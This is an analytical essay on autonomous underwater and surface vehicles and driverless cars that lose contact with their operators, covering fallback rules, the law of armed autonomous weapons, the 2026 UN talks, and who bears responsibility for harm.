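A navy has to consider who will find a stranded vehicle. In September 2026, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had captured an uncrewed American vehicle at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. *US admits underwater drone loss as Iran claims seizure* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the United States confirmed losing an autonomous underwater drone, which it described as an "older model". The two accounts are compatible, but confirming the loss does not confirm the capture.

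A research AUV in trouble should surface and broadcast its position. Near an opposing navy, doing so would reveal its position to both sides, and the nearer boat would probably recover it. Lying on the seabed is quieter, but shallow water gives little protection, and the owner may not find the vehicle either. The vehicle could also erase its data or flood itself, but then a false alarm could destroy a working vehicle, so planners would need a much longer timer for that step than for turning for home.

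### When the controlling ship is gone

The first American carrier strike group to include an uncrewed surface vessel set out in October 2026. The US Navy did not disclose which vessel it was or what it carried. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, published that November, raises the question of what happens to such vessels if the ship controlling them is lost.

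The usual fallbacks work poorly here. An uncrewed vessel cannot return to a ship that has sunk, and home may be far away. The head of the navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, spoke of having to cross 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific, which would take three weeks at 10 knots. The vessel also can't easily tell whether its ship has sunk, because warships often stop transmitting to avoid detection. If it were set to leave after a short loss of contact, it would leave whenever its commander chose to keep quiet.

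A navy could give each vessel a ranked list of ships that may take command, each with a code to prove its identity. If the first ship were silent for, say, 12 hours, the vessel would accept orders from the second. But if the first ship was only hiding and starts transmitting again, two commanders may believe the vessel is theirs. To prevent this, the second ship could keep command until it explicitly hands it back. An enemy who captured a ship could still use its codes, so the other ships would need a way to remove it from the list. A mistake would be far more serious if the vessel carried weapons.

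If no ship on the list answers, the vessel can go to a meeting point agreed before departure, provided friendly ships can still reach it. Planners would want several such points, since an enemy who learned of one could wait there.

### How much planners can fix in advance

A single action is rarely safe throughout a mission, but planners can usually set a rule for choosing an action based on conditions the vehicle can measure. An AUV could surface after a fault in open water, but retrace its track if it had passed the ice edge. A spacecraft can enter safe mode at any time except during a few listed manoeuvres. A car could pull over after losing its link, but stay still after a collision. These rules are short enough for people to read and test before departure, and planners can write them without foreseeing the particular fault.

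The rule fails if the fault also removes the information or power needed to follow it. An AUV that has lost track of its position may not know whether it is under ice. The Cruise car applied its rule to the wrong kind of crash. JPL's designers generally assume only one fault happens at a time, because the fault responses would otherwise become too complicated to predict.

Total loss of power is the hardest case because no software will be running to choose a response. Many AUVs carry a weight that drops when the power fails, so the vehicle floats up. Because this response can't depend on where the vehicle is, someone has to decide before the dive whether to leave the mechanism fitted. On a mission that goes from open water to beneath an ice shelf, either choice will be wrong for part of the route.

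## May a vehicle out of contact use force?

For a weapon, the safest fallback after losing control is usually to become harmless, and a treaty has required this of some naval weapons for over a century. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 followed the Russo-Japanese War, whose leftover mines went on sinking civilian ships after the fighting had ended. Its first article, in the text published by the US State Department, forbids navies to:

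- lay unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless they become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them
- lay anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose
- use torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

### What the 1907 rule assumes

The article treats uncontrolled movement as the main danger. It allows an anchored mine to stay live for years with nobody controlling it, because the mine remains where its owner put it. The rule is also technically easy to meet, since a timer or a switch attached to the mooring can disarm a mine without recognising a ship or receiving a message.

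UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes the hour as running from deployment, but in the treaty it runs from the loss of control. That difference would matter for an armed AUV, and the negotiators of 1907 had no reason to settle what counts as control of such a vehicle. If the people who set its limits before departure still control it, the hour never starts. If control requires a working link, the hour starts soon after the vehicle dives, and the vehicle would spend most of its mission disarmed.

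The convention also applies only if every country in the war has joined it. According to a Naval War College article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. It effectively excludes influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure without touching it. The article still concludes that the convention has influenced customary law on sea mines.

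UNIDIR contrasts this regulation with the treatment of Captor, an American torpedo tethered in the sea. Captor lies dormant until a passing object matches a signature stored before deployment, then attacks. Nobody updates the signatures or approves the attack. UNIDIR asks whether Captor has raised so little concern partly because it hardly moves.

An armed AUV could choose a target, as Captor does, and could also travel far from where it was launched. A mine drifting at half a knot travels less than 1 km in its permitted hour. A vehicle moving at 4 knots, MUM's top speed, covers more than 7 km in an hour and over 5,000 km in 30 days.

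Lawyers must also decide whether such a vehicle is a weapon or a vessel. As UNIDIR explains, vessels have duties that weapons don't, including searching for and helping shipwrecked people after an engagement. An AUV that sank a ship could not take survivors aboard, and calling for help would reveal its position.

### News that doesn't reach the vehicle

Force is the hardest case for anyone who opposes withholding control from the vehicle, because the vehicle may do something irreversible based on facts that have changed. An AUV can follow a rule about its battery because it can measure its charge, but it has no instrument that can detect a ceasefire signed while it is out of contact.

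A submerged vehicle that recognises ships by sound might attack a ship whose crew has surrendered by radio or by lowering their flag, because the ship's engine would sound the same as before. People ashore may also discover a mistake in the vehicle's instructions, for example that a civilian ferry has the same engines as the warship it was sent to attack. They could not cancel the attack without a communication link.

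Crewed vessels have had this problem too. On 7 May 1945, two days after the German navy's order to stop attacking took effect, the submarine U-2336 sank two merchant ships off Scotland. Its commander reportedly had not received the order, but he at least could have, and he would have understood it.

Suppose that an armed vehicle meets a ship matching its target description once every 10 days on average, and attacks every one it meets. A ceasefire begins at a random moment between two contacts with its operators. If *t* days remain until the next contact, the chance of an attack during the ceasefire is 1 − e^(−t/10). Averaging over all the possible moments gives:

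| Time between contacts | Average time before the vehicle learns of the ceasefire | Chance that it attacks during the ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 1% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 5% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 28% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 68% |

These numbers are invented, and real warships might go home after a ceasefire or move more freely. But the risk depends on how long the permission to attack lasts without renewal, and a navy can set that period before departure.

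### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, separates semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, from autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves once a person has activated them. The 2012 edition required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to ensure that degraded or lost communications would not lead the weapons to "autonomously select and engage" any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

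A weapon that needs a person to choose its targets may not start choosing them itself when it loses contact with that person. It may still complete an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, even if the reason for the attack no longer exists. The target may be a "specific target group" rather than a single ship. A convoy presumably counts as such a group, but it is less clear whether all enemy submarines in a certain bay would.

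The clause also doesn't cover weapons that the Pentagon classes as autonomous from the start. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use. If those officials approved, a navy could build a vehicle that selects its own targets throughout a patrol out of contact.

The 2012 text also required weapons to complete an engagement within the time their commander intended. A weapon that couldn't do so had to stop the engagement or get input from an operator before continuing. A vehicle out of contact can't get that input, so it would have to stop the engagement.

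The Pentagon replaced this edition in 2023. The newer directive requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, which leaves room for a person to exercise that judgement before launch. In June 2026, President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). He also ordered an update of the directive, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September (IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*). The 2012 clause is therefore not a settled statement of present policy.

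Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions. For vehicles out of contact, changing a definition could matter as much as changing the clause itself, because a rule for semi-autonomous weapons does not apply to a vehicle that the Pentagon classifies as autonomous.

### The case for limits set before launch

Defenders of such weapons say that a commander who restricts the type of target, the area and the duration has already exercised judgement. People have accepted this reasoning for mines and torpedoes. UNIDIR also points out that poor communications have always forced navies to give their commanders a lot of freedom.

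*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recommends combining three kinds of control. These are useful for testing this argument, and the right-hand column applies them to an AUV.

| Kind of control | Examples | When the AUV is out of contact |
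|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon's use | Target type, area, duration, a means of deactivation | Limits still work if the vehicle can measure them, but it must deactivate itself |
| Control of the surroundings | Using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out | Works for as long as the navy can keep the area clear |
| Supervision | A person watches and intervenes if necessary | Unavailable until contact returns |

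They say the law requires the user to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them as necessary to comply with it. In some cases, a commander could plausibly meet this requirement without supervising the weapon. Suppose a navy closes a narrow strait to civilian traffic and sends an AUV there for 12 hours to attack only submerged submarines of a type that only the enemy operates. The commander knows fairly well what the vehicle might encounter. An officer ashore who had to approve the attack from a few numbers sent by sound might add very little to the commander's judgement.

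Some attacks also leave no time for approval. In a United Nations transcript of a 2026 meeting, one delegation objects to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system." The delegation says this contradicts the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

The air-defence example is a persuasive case for autonomous force when humans are too slow to approve each shot, but less so when they are out of contact. An air-defence crew may be unable to judge each incoming missile, but they can switch the system off when they hear of a ceasefire, so they are on the loop for the operation as a whole. The commander of a submerged AUV cannot switch it off while it is out of contact.

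Limits can also fail without the vehicle detecting it. If an AUV's estimate of its position drifts by 0.5% of the distance travelled, the estimate could be 5 km off after 1,000 km underwater. The vehicle might then attack outside its permitted area while its records showed it inside. A navy can allow for this with a wide margin at the boundary, but the margin has to grow each day the vehicle goes without a position fix.

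### The case for judging each attack

Critics argue that a commander can't judge an attack without knowing what it is. Boulanin and colleagues similarly say the core problem is that an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so its user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place.

The law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander might send an AUV to attack enemy supply ships in a defined area for three days. If one of those ships picked up 300 people from a sinking ferry on the second day, it would still be a supply ship in the area, and its engines would sound the same. Every limit the commander set would permit the attack, but a person who knew about the survivors would almost certainly refuse to carry it out.

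There is also a moral argument that someone should consider the particular people an attack will kill, instead of leaving their deaths to a match between a sensor reading and a stored description. This argument would apply even if the machine identified ships perfectly. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asks states to ban outright any weapon that by its nature cannot be under meaningful human control, which diplomats prefer to call "context-appropriate human judgment and control". A patrol lasting weeks without communication would be an obvious candidate for that ban, though a short mission with tight limits might not be.

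Taken literally, the demand that a person judge every attack would rule out Captor and most sea mines. A human submariner may also fire at a supply ship without knowing about the survivors aboard. However, the submariner can look again, receive a warning, or hesitate because something seems odd.

UNIDIR warns against relying on the argument, common among defenders, that few civilians are at risk because the sea is relatively empty. The open ocean may be mostly empty, but the waters navies care about most, such as the Red Sea and the areas around disputed islands in the South and East China Seas, are crowded or contested.

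I think the comparison with torpedoes supports the defenders only for short missions. A torpedo travelling 20 km at 50 knots arrives after about 13 minutes, and the person who fired it usually had a particular ship in mind. A vehicle on a month's patrol acts on a judgement that may be weeks old, about ships that nobody had identified when it left. Restricting the area and type of target makes that judgement more specific but can't keep it up to date.

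### Why a navy may want silence

An armed vehicle may be out of contact because its owner prefers it that way. UNIDIR distinguishes between whether communication is possible and whether it is desirable. Silence hides the vehicle and gives an opponent no signals to jam or use to take it over. But UNIDIR worries about long "lay and wait" missions, because a conflict might end while the weapon is still waiting.

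A navy could reduce the danger by making permission to attack expire. The vehicle might leave with permission for 24 hours, then disarm unless it received a coded renewal. It could still navigate home. This resembles the 1907 rule, except that the time limit is longer and the navy could rearm the vehicle when contact returns.

The vehicle could receive a renewal without transmitting. Navies already send messages to submerged submarines by very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates at most some tens of metres of seawater. An AUV could rise to listening depth once a day without surfacing. Because the link is one-way, the operator would not know whether the vehicle had received the renewal, but a vehicle that missed it would be disarmed.

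If permission to use force expires, an enemy could disarm every vehicle that depends on the broadcast by jamming it for a day. A navy defending its coast might reasonably object. It could choose a longer expiry time, but that would increase the risk of an attack after a ceasefire. Under thick ice, where the radio may not reach the vehicle at all, the navy would have to choose between keeping armed missions very short and relying on very old permissions.

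### What the UN talks agreed in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair of the expert group asked delegations whether people could exercise control indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". Under the group's approach, an armed AUV out of contact could be lawful only if people could exercise control in this way.

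The group's draft from that December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came close to that answer. It called for human judgement and control suited to the context, and listed measures that states "should" take to ensure them:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- keep the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
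- make sure that people can deactivate the system in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Because of the "and/or", an AUV that nobody could contact might still satisfy the measure on deactivation by carrying a timer that disarmed it. The draft did not say how soon the timer had to run out. It also did not require continuous supervision, although its measures included a responsible chain of command and human assessment of the legal obligations.

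The draft's definition covered systems that identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if someone had set the target parameters in advance. A commander could therefore claim to have exercised judgement by setting those parameters, but the weapon would still count as autonomous.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), as of 1 September 2026 the relevant paragraph still included the ability to deactivate or neutralise the system and assurances that only a human could change its target and mission parameters. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a final text days later.

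American and Russian diplomats had already weakened the text, according to an IANS report relaying a Washington Post investigation. They removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack, which was the provision closest to the critics' demand. They also removed language requiring weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable". The text still called for human control and judgement. IANS does not mention the deactivation measure in its account of the cuts, so it is unclear whether that measure survived.

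EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises a problem with the agreed definition of these systems. Earlier drafts covered weapons and components that were "functionally integrated", while the final one covers a combination merely "operating together". At sea, such a combination might include a distant seabed sensor that detects a submarine, software that identifies it and an AUV that attacks it. Its parts could change during a mission, so a lawyer might not be able to list in advance everything that needed legal review.

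In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the weakened text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The decision then went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a treaty supporter's account of the last night. At about 2 a.m., the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument,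 including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m., after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The conference agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, and the experts may recommend making it binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest.

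For now, an armed AUV is subject to the existing law of war. No new treaty requires its owner to stay in contact with it or specifies when the vehicle must disarm.

### What navies disclose about armed underwater vehicles

Governments publish much more about these vehicles' potential payloads than about who can stop them. UNIDIR observed in 2015 that few countries had been as open about their policies as the United States, whose directive is public.

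The US Navy has said it wants its large uncrewed submarine, Orca, to lay mines, and MUM's builder has shown a minelaying version. Laying a mine and using it to sink a ship are separate decisions. People could choose the exact position of each mine before departure, and the vehicle could return without choosing a target. The mine would remain long after the vehicle's mission ended, so it needs its own limits on what it may attack and for how long.

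Official descriptions can also be vague about force. UNIDIR discusses Sea Hunter, an American project for an uncrewed surface vessel that would follow submarines for months. Its sponsors spoke of "autonomous interactions with an intelligent adversary". UNIDIR notes that some people might worry that this included attacking, but the phrase could equally describe following a submarine trying to escape. The phrase is therefore not evidence that anyone planned to let the vessel fire.

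Russia's Poseidon is the most extreme case. President Putin presented it in 2018 as a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle able to carry a nuclear warhead, and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it. Those are official claims, while estimates of its speed and accounts of how it would be used in a war come largely from outside analysts and the press. Russia has said little publicly about whether anyone could recall it after launch.

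Some analysts have suggested that Poseidon travels at about 70 knots. At that speed, it would need more than three days to travel 10,000 km, whereas a ballistic missile covers a similar distance in about half an hour. The two sides could agree to a ceasefire while Poseidon was still on its way, and its owners would then need a way to transmit that news to the vehicle.

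## Who answers for a decision nobody could stop?

If an armed vehicle is out of contact when a ceasefire begins and then sinks a ship, the crew's families will want someone to answer for it. Civilian cases are usually less serious. An out-of-range AUV might break a telecommunications cable, tear a fishing net or wreck another team's instruments. The person who launched it could not have stopped it at the time and may truthfully say they never expected the damage. If nobody else controlled the decision either, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody seems fairly answerable.

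### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004, in an article about machines that learn from experience. Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Their arguments can be combined as follows:

1. A person is fairly to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause, which means they could have foreseen the harm and prevented it.
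2. A sufficiently autonomous machine can do things that its makers and operators could neither foresee nor prevent.
3. So its makers and operators are not fairly to blame when such an act does harm.
4. The machine can't take the blame either, because it cannot suffer a punishment.
5. So nobody is to blame.
6. Sparrow adds that it is wrong to fight a war with weapons whose killings nobody can justly answer for, so armies should not use them.

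Lost contact strengthens only the part of premise 2 about prevention. Nobody can stop an AUV that is out of range, however well they understand it, but losing contact doesn't make the vehicle harder to predict. A simple torpedo, for example, does what its makers built it to do whether or not anyone can reach it.

Operators also usually know beforehand that they will lose contact. We don't excuse a driver who chooses to shut their eyes for ten seconds and hits a pedestrian they couldn't see. Someone who sends an AUV under ice has similarly chosen to give up the power to intervene, though often for a much better reason. Lost contact is a better excuse when it is unexpected, such as when a modem fails in a harbour where it has always worked.

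Argo floats, which drift through the ocean measuring temperature and salinity, are a useful comparison because they make no decisions at all. Nobody can steer them, and most sink when their batteries run out. *Ethics of marine robots* (Larbey, Studley and colleagues, 2021), a report hosted by the Future Marine Research Infrastructure programme, asks who would be responsible if a float drifted into a shipping lane and hit a vessel, since the float had not decided to go there. The people who chose to release the float seem answerable for whether the risk was reasonable. A responsibility gap therefore arises only if nobody can intervene and the vehicle does something that its makers and operators had no good reason to expect.

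### Control without a live link

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that people can control a machine without being able to intervene while it acts. It starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of how people control their own actions. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted that method as their own, so they can't blame the coin for the result.

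Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act. They set two conditions for meaningful human control, and a system must meet both:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person also understands that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

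A system can produce good results while tracking the wrong thing. One image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

Drunk driving is a familiar example of tracing. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we trace their responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink.

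Neither condition requires a communication link. Unlike Albrecht and colleagues, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore allow that a person in command could have meaningful control over an AUV under ice if the vehicle and preparations were good enough.

Meaningful control in this sense doesn't make an action right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls the weapon and is to blame for the attack.

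### A cable broken out of range

Suppose a research AUV collects mud by pushing a steel tube into the seabed. Its planners program it to stay at least 500 m from charted cables and not to push the tube in if its magnetic sensor detects a cable. On its second day out of communication range, it drives the tube through a telecommunications cable. Who should answer for this depends on why it happened.

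| Cause | Did the AUV respond to the right reasons and facts? | Did anyone understand the risk and accept responsibility for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The planners knew about the cable and thought the sample was worth the damage | Yes, it carried out their bad decision | Yes, the planners |
| The AUV's position estimate was 600 m out | No, it avoided the place where it calculated the cable was | Yes, if the planners knew how far the estimate could drift |
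| The cable was on no chart, and the sensor missed it | Usually, but not this time | Yes, if the planners knew the sensor could miss cables |
| The engineers knew the sensor missed unpowered cables, but the planners thought it detected them all | No | No |

In the first case, the planners are plainly to blame. In the second, they should have widened the 500 m margin as the position error grew, and they are to blame if a competent planner would have done so. The third may be nobody's fault. The tracking condition requires only reasonable reliability, so one missed cable doesn't prove that the AUV failed to meet it.

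The fourth case resembles a military example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. No single person satisfies both parts of the tracing condition, so there is arguably a responsibility gap.

But someone should have made sure that the planners knew what the engineers knew. If an organisation gave nobody that job, its managers can answer for the omission. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that operators have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. An AUV's planners have to check before the dive, because they can't do so again until it is over.

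Losing contact weakens tracking more than tracing. Tracing depends on what the planners understood at departure, which doesn't change when the link fails. But an AUV out of range can respond only to the reasons it left with and the facts it can sense, so news of a newly laid cable or a ceasefire would not reach it. A vehicle can therefore leave port under meaningful human control and gradually lose it. Planners can slow this loss by choosing an area where little will change, just as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving automated cars their own lanes if they cannot safely mix with cyclists.

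The two conditions leave a lot to judgement. Somebody has to decide whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the vehicle must respond to them. A cable's owner, for example, may want a wider margin than a scientist does, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree. A company might also claim to satisfy the tracing condition by sending one employee on a short course and calling that person responsible.

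### Two missions for small naval AUVs

*Military autonomous underwater vehicles* (Tärnholm and Liwång, 2022) applies the law of the sea and the idea of meaningful human control to two imaginary missions. In both, the fictional state of Southland is in conflict with Northland, while Eastland is neutral. The vehicles cross an archipelago with narrow straits, shipping lanes, fishing grounds and a demilitarised zone. Each mission lasts three weeks without human interaction.

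In the first, an unarmed AUV travels to the waters outside a Northland harbour, records the ships entering and leaving, and brings the information home. In the second, an armed AUV waits at the edge of Northland's territorial waters and uses force against designated ships.

Many of the legal duties depend on ordinary technical performance. The AUV must navigate well enough to stay out of the demilitarised zone and Eastland's waters. It must also avoid collisions and fishing nets, whether lawyers classify it as a vessel, a sensor or a weapon. After three weeks at 1 m/s, an uncorrected drift of 0.5% of the distance travelled would put its position estimate off by 9 km. A commander who knew this and still planned a route 2 km from Eastland's waters could hardly blame the vehicle for entering them.

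Tärnholm and Liwång think control of the unarmed vehicle mainly serves to ensure the mission succeeds, because a small AUV can do relatively little harm. Control of the armed one matters far more, because its commander has to answer for a target the vehicle may select weeks after departure.

They want each decision to be traceable to somebody with moral and technical understanding. But they also argue that debates about law and ethics concentrate on unlikely worst cases, and that people judge a machine's mistake more harshly than a human's. They propose using unarmed systems first to learn how reliable the systems are. This is sensible, but three weeks of successful spying would be little evidence of whether the same AUV could recognise a ship that had surrendered. The missions are thought experiments, so they can show where responsibility might become unclear, but not how often it would.

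### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers think the worry is exaggerated. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges pessimists to say exactly when a responsibility gap occurs and why it would be bad, and doubts that they can do either convincingly. People already live with harms that are nobody's fault, such as a tree falling on a car in a storm.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and deny that such gaps exist. In their view, either nobody is to blame for a harm caused by an autonomous machine, or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who shaped the machine. They think the real problem is whether the machine's risk is morally acceptable.

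Their view suits the broken cable, because the cable's owner mainly wants the repair paid for, and that doesn't require anyone to be at fault. Suppose one mission in 2,000 breaks a cable and each repair costs £1 million. An insurer could cover the average loss for £500 a mission, plus its own costs. The law could make the AUV's owner pay regardless of the cause, which would give owners a motive to make accidents rarer.

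Money is less adequate when someone has died, because the family may also want an explanation, an apology and some assurance that it won't happen again. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat the responsibility gap as four problems: who is to blame, whether anyone can explain what happened, whether public bodies answer to citizens, and whether the people involved feel obliged to prevent harm.

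Lost contact makes the gap in explanation, in particular, much worse. Larbey and colleagues say that people must be able to identify the chain of action behind a harm so that they can prevent another. This is often possible when an AUV returns with its recordings, but if it disappears, as Ran did beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf, the evidence is lost with it. An owner who pays for the damage still can't tell the victims what went wrong. Designers could reduce this problem in open water with a recorder that detaches and floats to the surface, but an ice shelf would trap the recorder along with the vehicle.

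The sceptics are right that victims can still be helped when nobody can be blamed. However, an organisation should not be able to escape blame by choosing to lose contact with its vehicle, because the least careful operators would then have a reason to do so.

### The moral crumple zone

People often find someone to blame quickly, and it may be the wrong person. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this danger a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator closest to an accident absorbs the blame, despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation and the company behind it.

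The remote agent who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin could easily end up in this position. The agent may deserve some blame, but Waymo's system sent the agent an ambiguous question and let the car proceed on one person's reply. Disciplining the agent would leave both faults in place for the next agent.

A supervisor may have the authority to intervene but rarely enough time to use it. Suppose a company has one person ashore watching several autonomous ferries. Over some years, the ferries have 100 emergencies, and 85 of them unfold too quickly for anyone to respond. Even a perfect supervisor could prevent only 15 accidents. If the company's reports describe the other 85 as failures to intervene, the company is blaming the supervisor for accidents that nobody in that job could have prevented.

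One fair test of a supervisor's stop button is how many more accidents would happen without it. If there would be no more, the button only moves blame from the company to the supervisor. It may even make the public less safe, because the company has less reason to repair a design when it can replace an employee instead.

The power to intervene can also mean little even when there is enough time to use it. Firlej and Taeihagh quote American diplomats who observed that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little judgement if they approve the strikes it recommends by pressing a button reflexively.

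Companies might reply that the supervisor accepted responsibility by taking the job, although some MUM interviewees doubted that anyone would willingly accept it without full control. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* examines whether a person can take responsibility for harm caused by an AI system simply by declaring that they do. This seems more plausible for some kinds of responsibility than others. A ferry company's director can promise to explain an accident, apologise for it and compensate the victims. But a declaration can't make someone guilty of an error they didn't make, and an employee who signs one to keep their job has not really volunteered.

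Naming a person to answer for accidents can still protect the public if that person has the power to act earlier. A supervisor who cannot stop a ferry in time may be able to keep it in port in fog, refuse to watch more than three ferries at once, or insist on a repair. Someone who expects to answer for an accident has a good reason to use these powers.

### Rules that name a responsible person

Four sets of civil rules show how lawmakers have divided responsibility so far. The IMO's non-binding code for autonomous cargo ships took effect on 1 July 2026, and its text is in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026). Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas under a "technical supervisor". California's 2018 rules for testing cars without a driver required a remote operator, and another state law took effect in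 July 2026. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems.

| Rule | Who oversees | What they must be able to do | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO code | A master, aboard or ashore, with any remote crew | Understand the system's outputs, supervise it, check its decisions and override it | The ship enters a planned fallback state if it can no longer stay within its approved operating conditions |
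| Germany | A technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres that the car proposes, switch off its self-driving, and contact the passengers after a safety stop | The car stops by itself in the safest place it can and turns on its hazard lights |
| California | The company's remote operators | Follow the car's location and condition, and talk to passengers and emergency crews | The car must be able to reach a safe stop without human help |
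| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned by the organisation using the system | Understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely | Article 14 doesn't say |

The IMO code covers lost contact in the most detail. Each ship needs an "operational envelope", which describes what the ship can do and under what conditions, including where it will have coverage. The planned fallback must be testable and avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. But losing the link doesn't necessarily trigger the fallback. If the approved envelope includes a stretch without coverage, the ship can continue through it, so the people who approve the envelope share responsibility for what happens there.

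The code also offers some protection against the moral crumple zone. According to gCaptain, the master's role cannot be purely nominal. A remote control centre needs a separate certificate for every ship it operates, and adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a new review. This should make it harder for a company to keep assigning more ships to one person and then blame that person for missing something.

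Germany's technical supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously. When a manoeuvre needs approval, the car must request it with enough time in reserve, a condition that later versions of Sheridan and Verplank's sixth level left out. The car must also reject any manoeuvre that would endanger someone, and stop instead. This gives the supervisor and people near the car some protection if a misleading picture leads the supervisor to make a poor choice. The car's registered keeper remains liable for damage even when nobody was at fault.

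California's 2026 law puts more of the responsibility on the company. When a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, the police can send its manufacturer a notice. The company must keep a telephone line open for emergency crews and fit its cars with a device that lets them speak to a remote operator. Officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. Such an instruction might have helped the firefighters whom Waymo cars blocked during San Francisco's power cut, if the cars could still receive it and move.

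Article 14 places many demands on the human overseer, including awareness of automation bias. Its "stop" button or similar procedure must halt the system in a safe state, which would rule out an abort that leaves two spacecraft drifting close together. But a stop button on shore won't work when an AUV is out of range, and Article 14 has no special provision for this. A separate article on robustness mentions backup and fail-safe plans.

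These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. Article 14 will apply directly to few of the vehicles discussed here, because the Act excludes military systems and those developed solely for scientific research, and it affects road vehicles mainly through their own approval rules.

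Underwater vehicles are largely missing from all four. The IMO code doesn't cover research AUVs, and it excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service. Larbey and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had formally settled who holds authority over an underwater vehicle. It might be an accompanying diver, a remote operator or whoever wrote the software.

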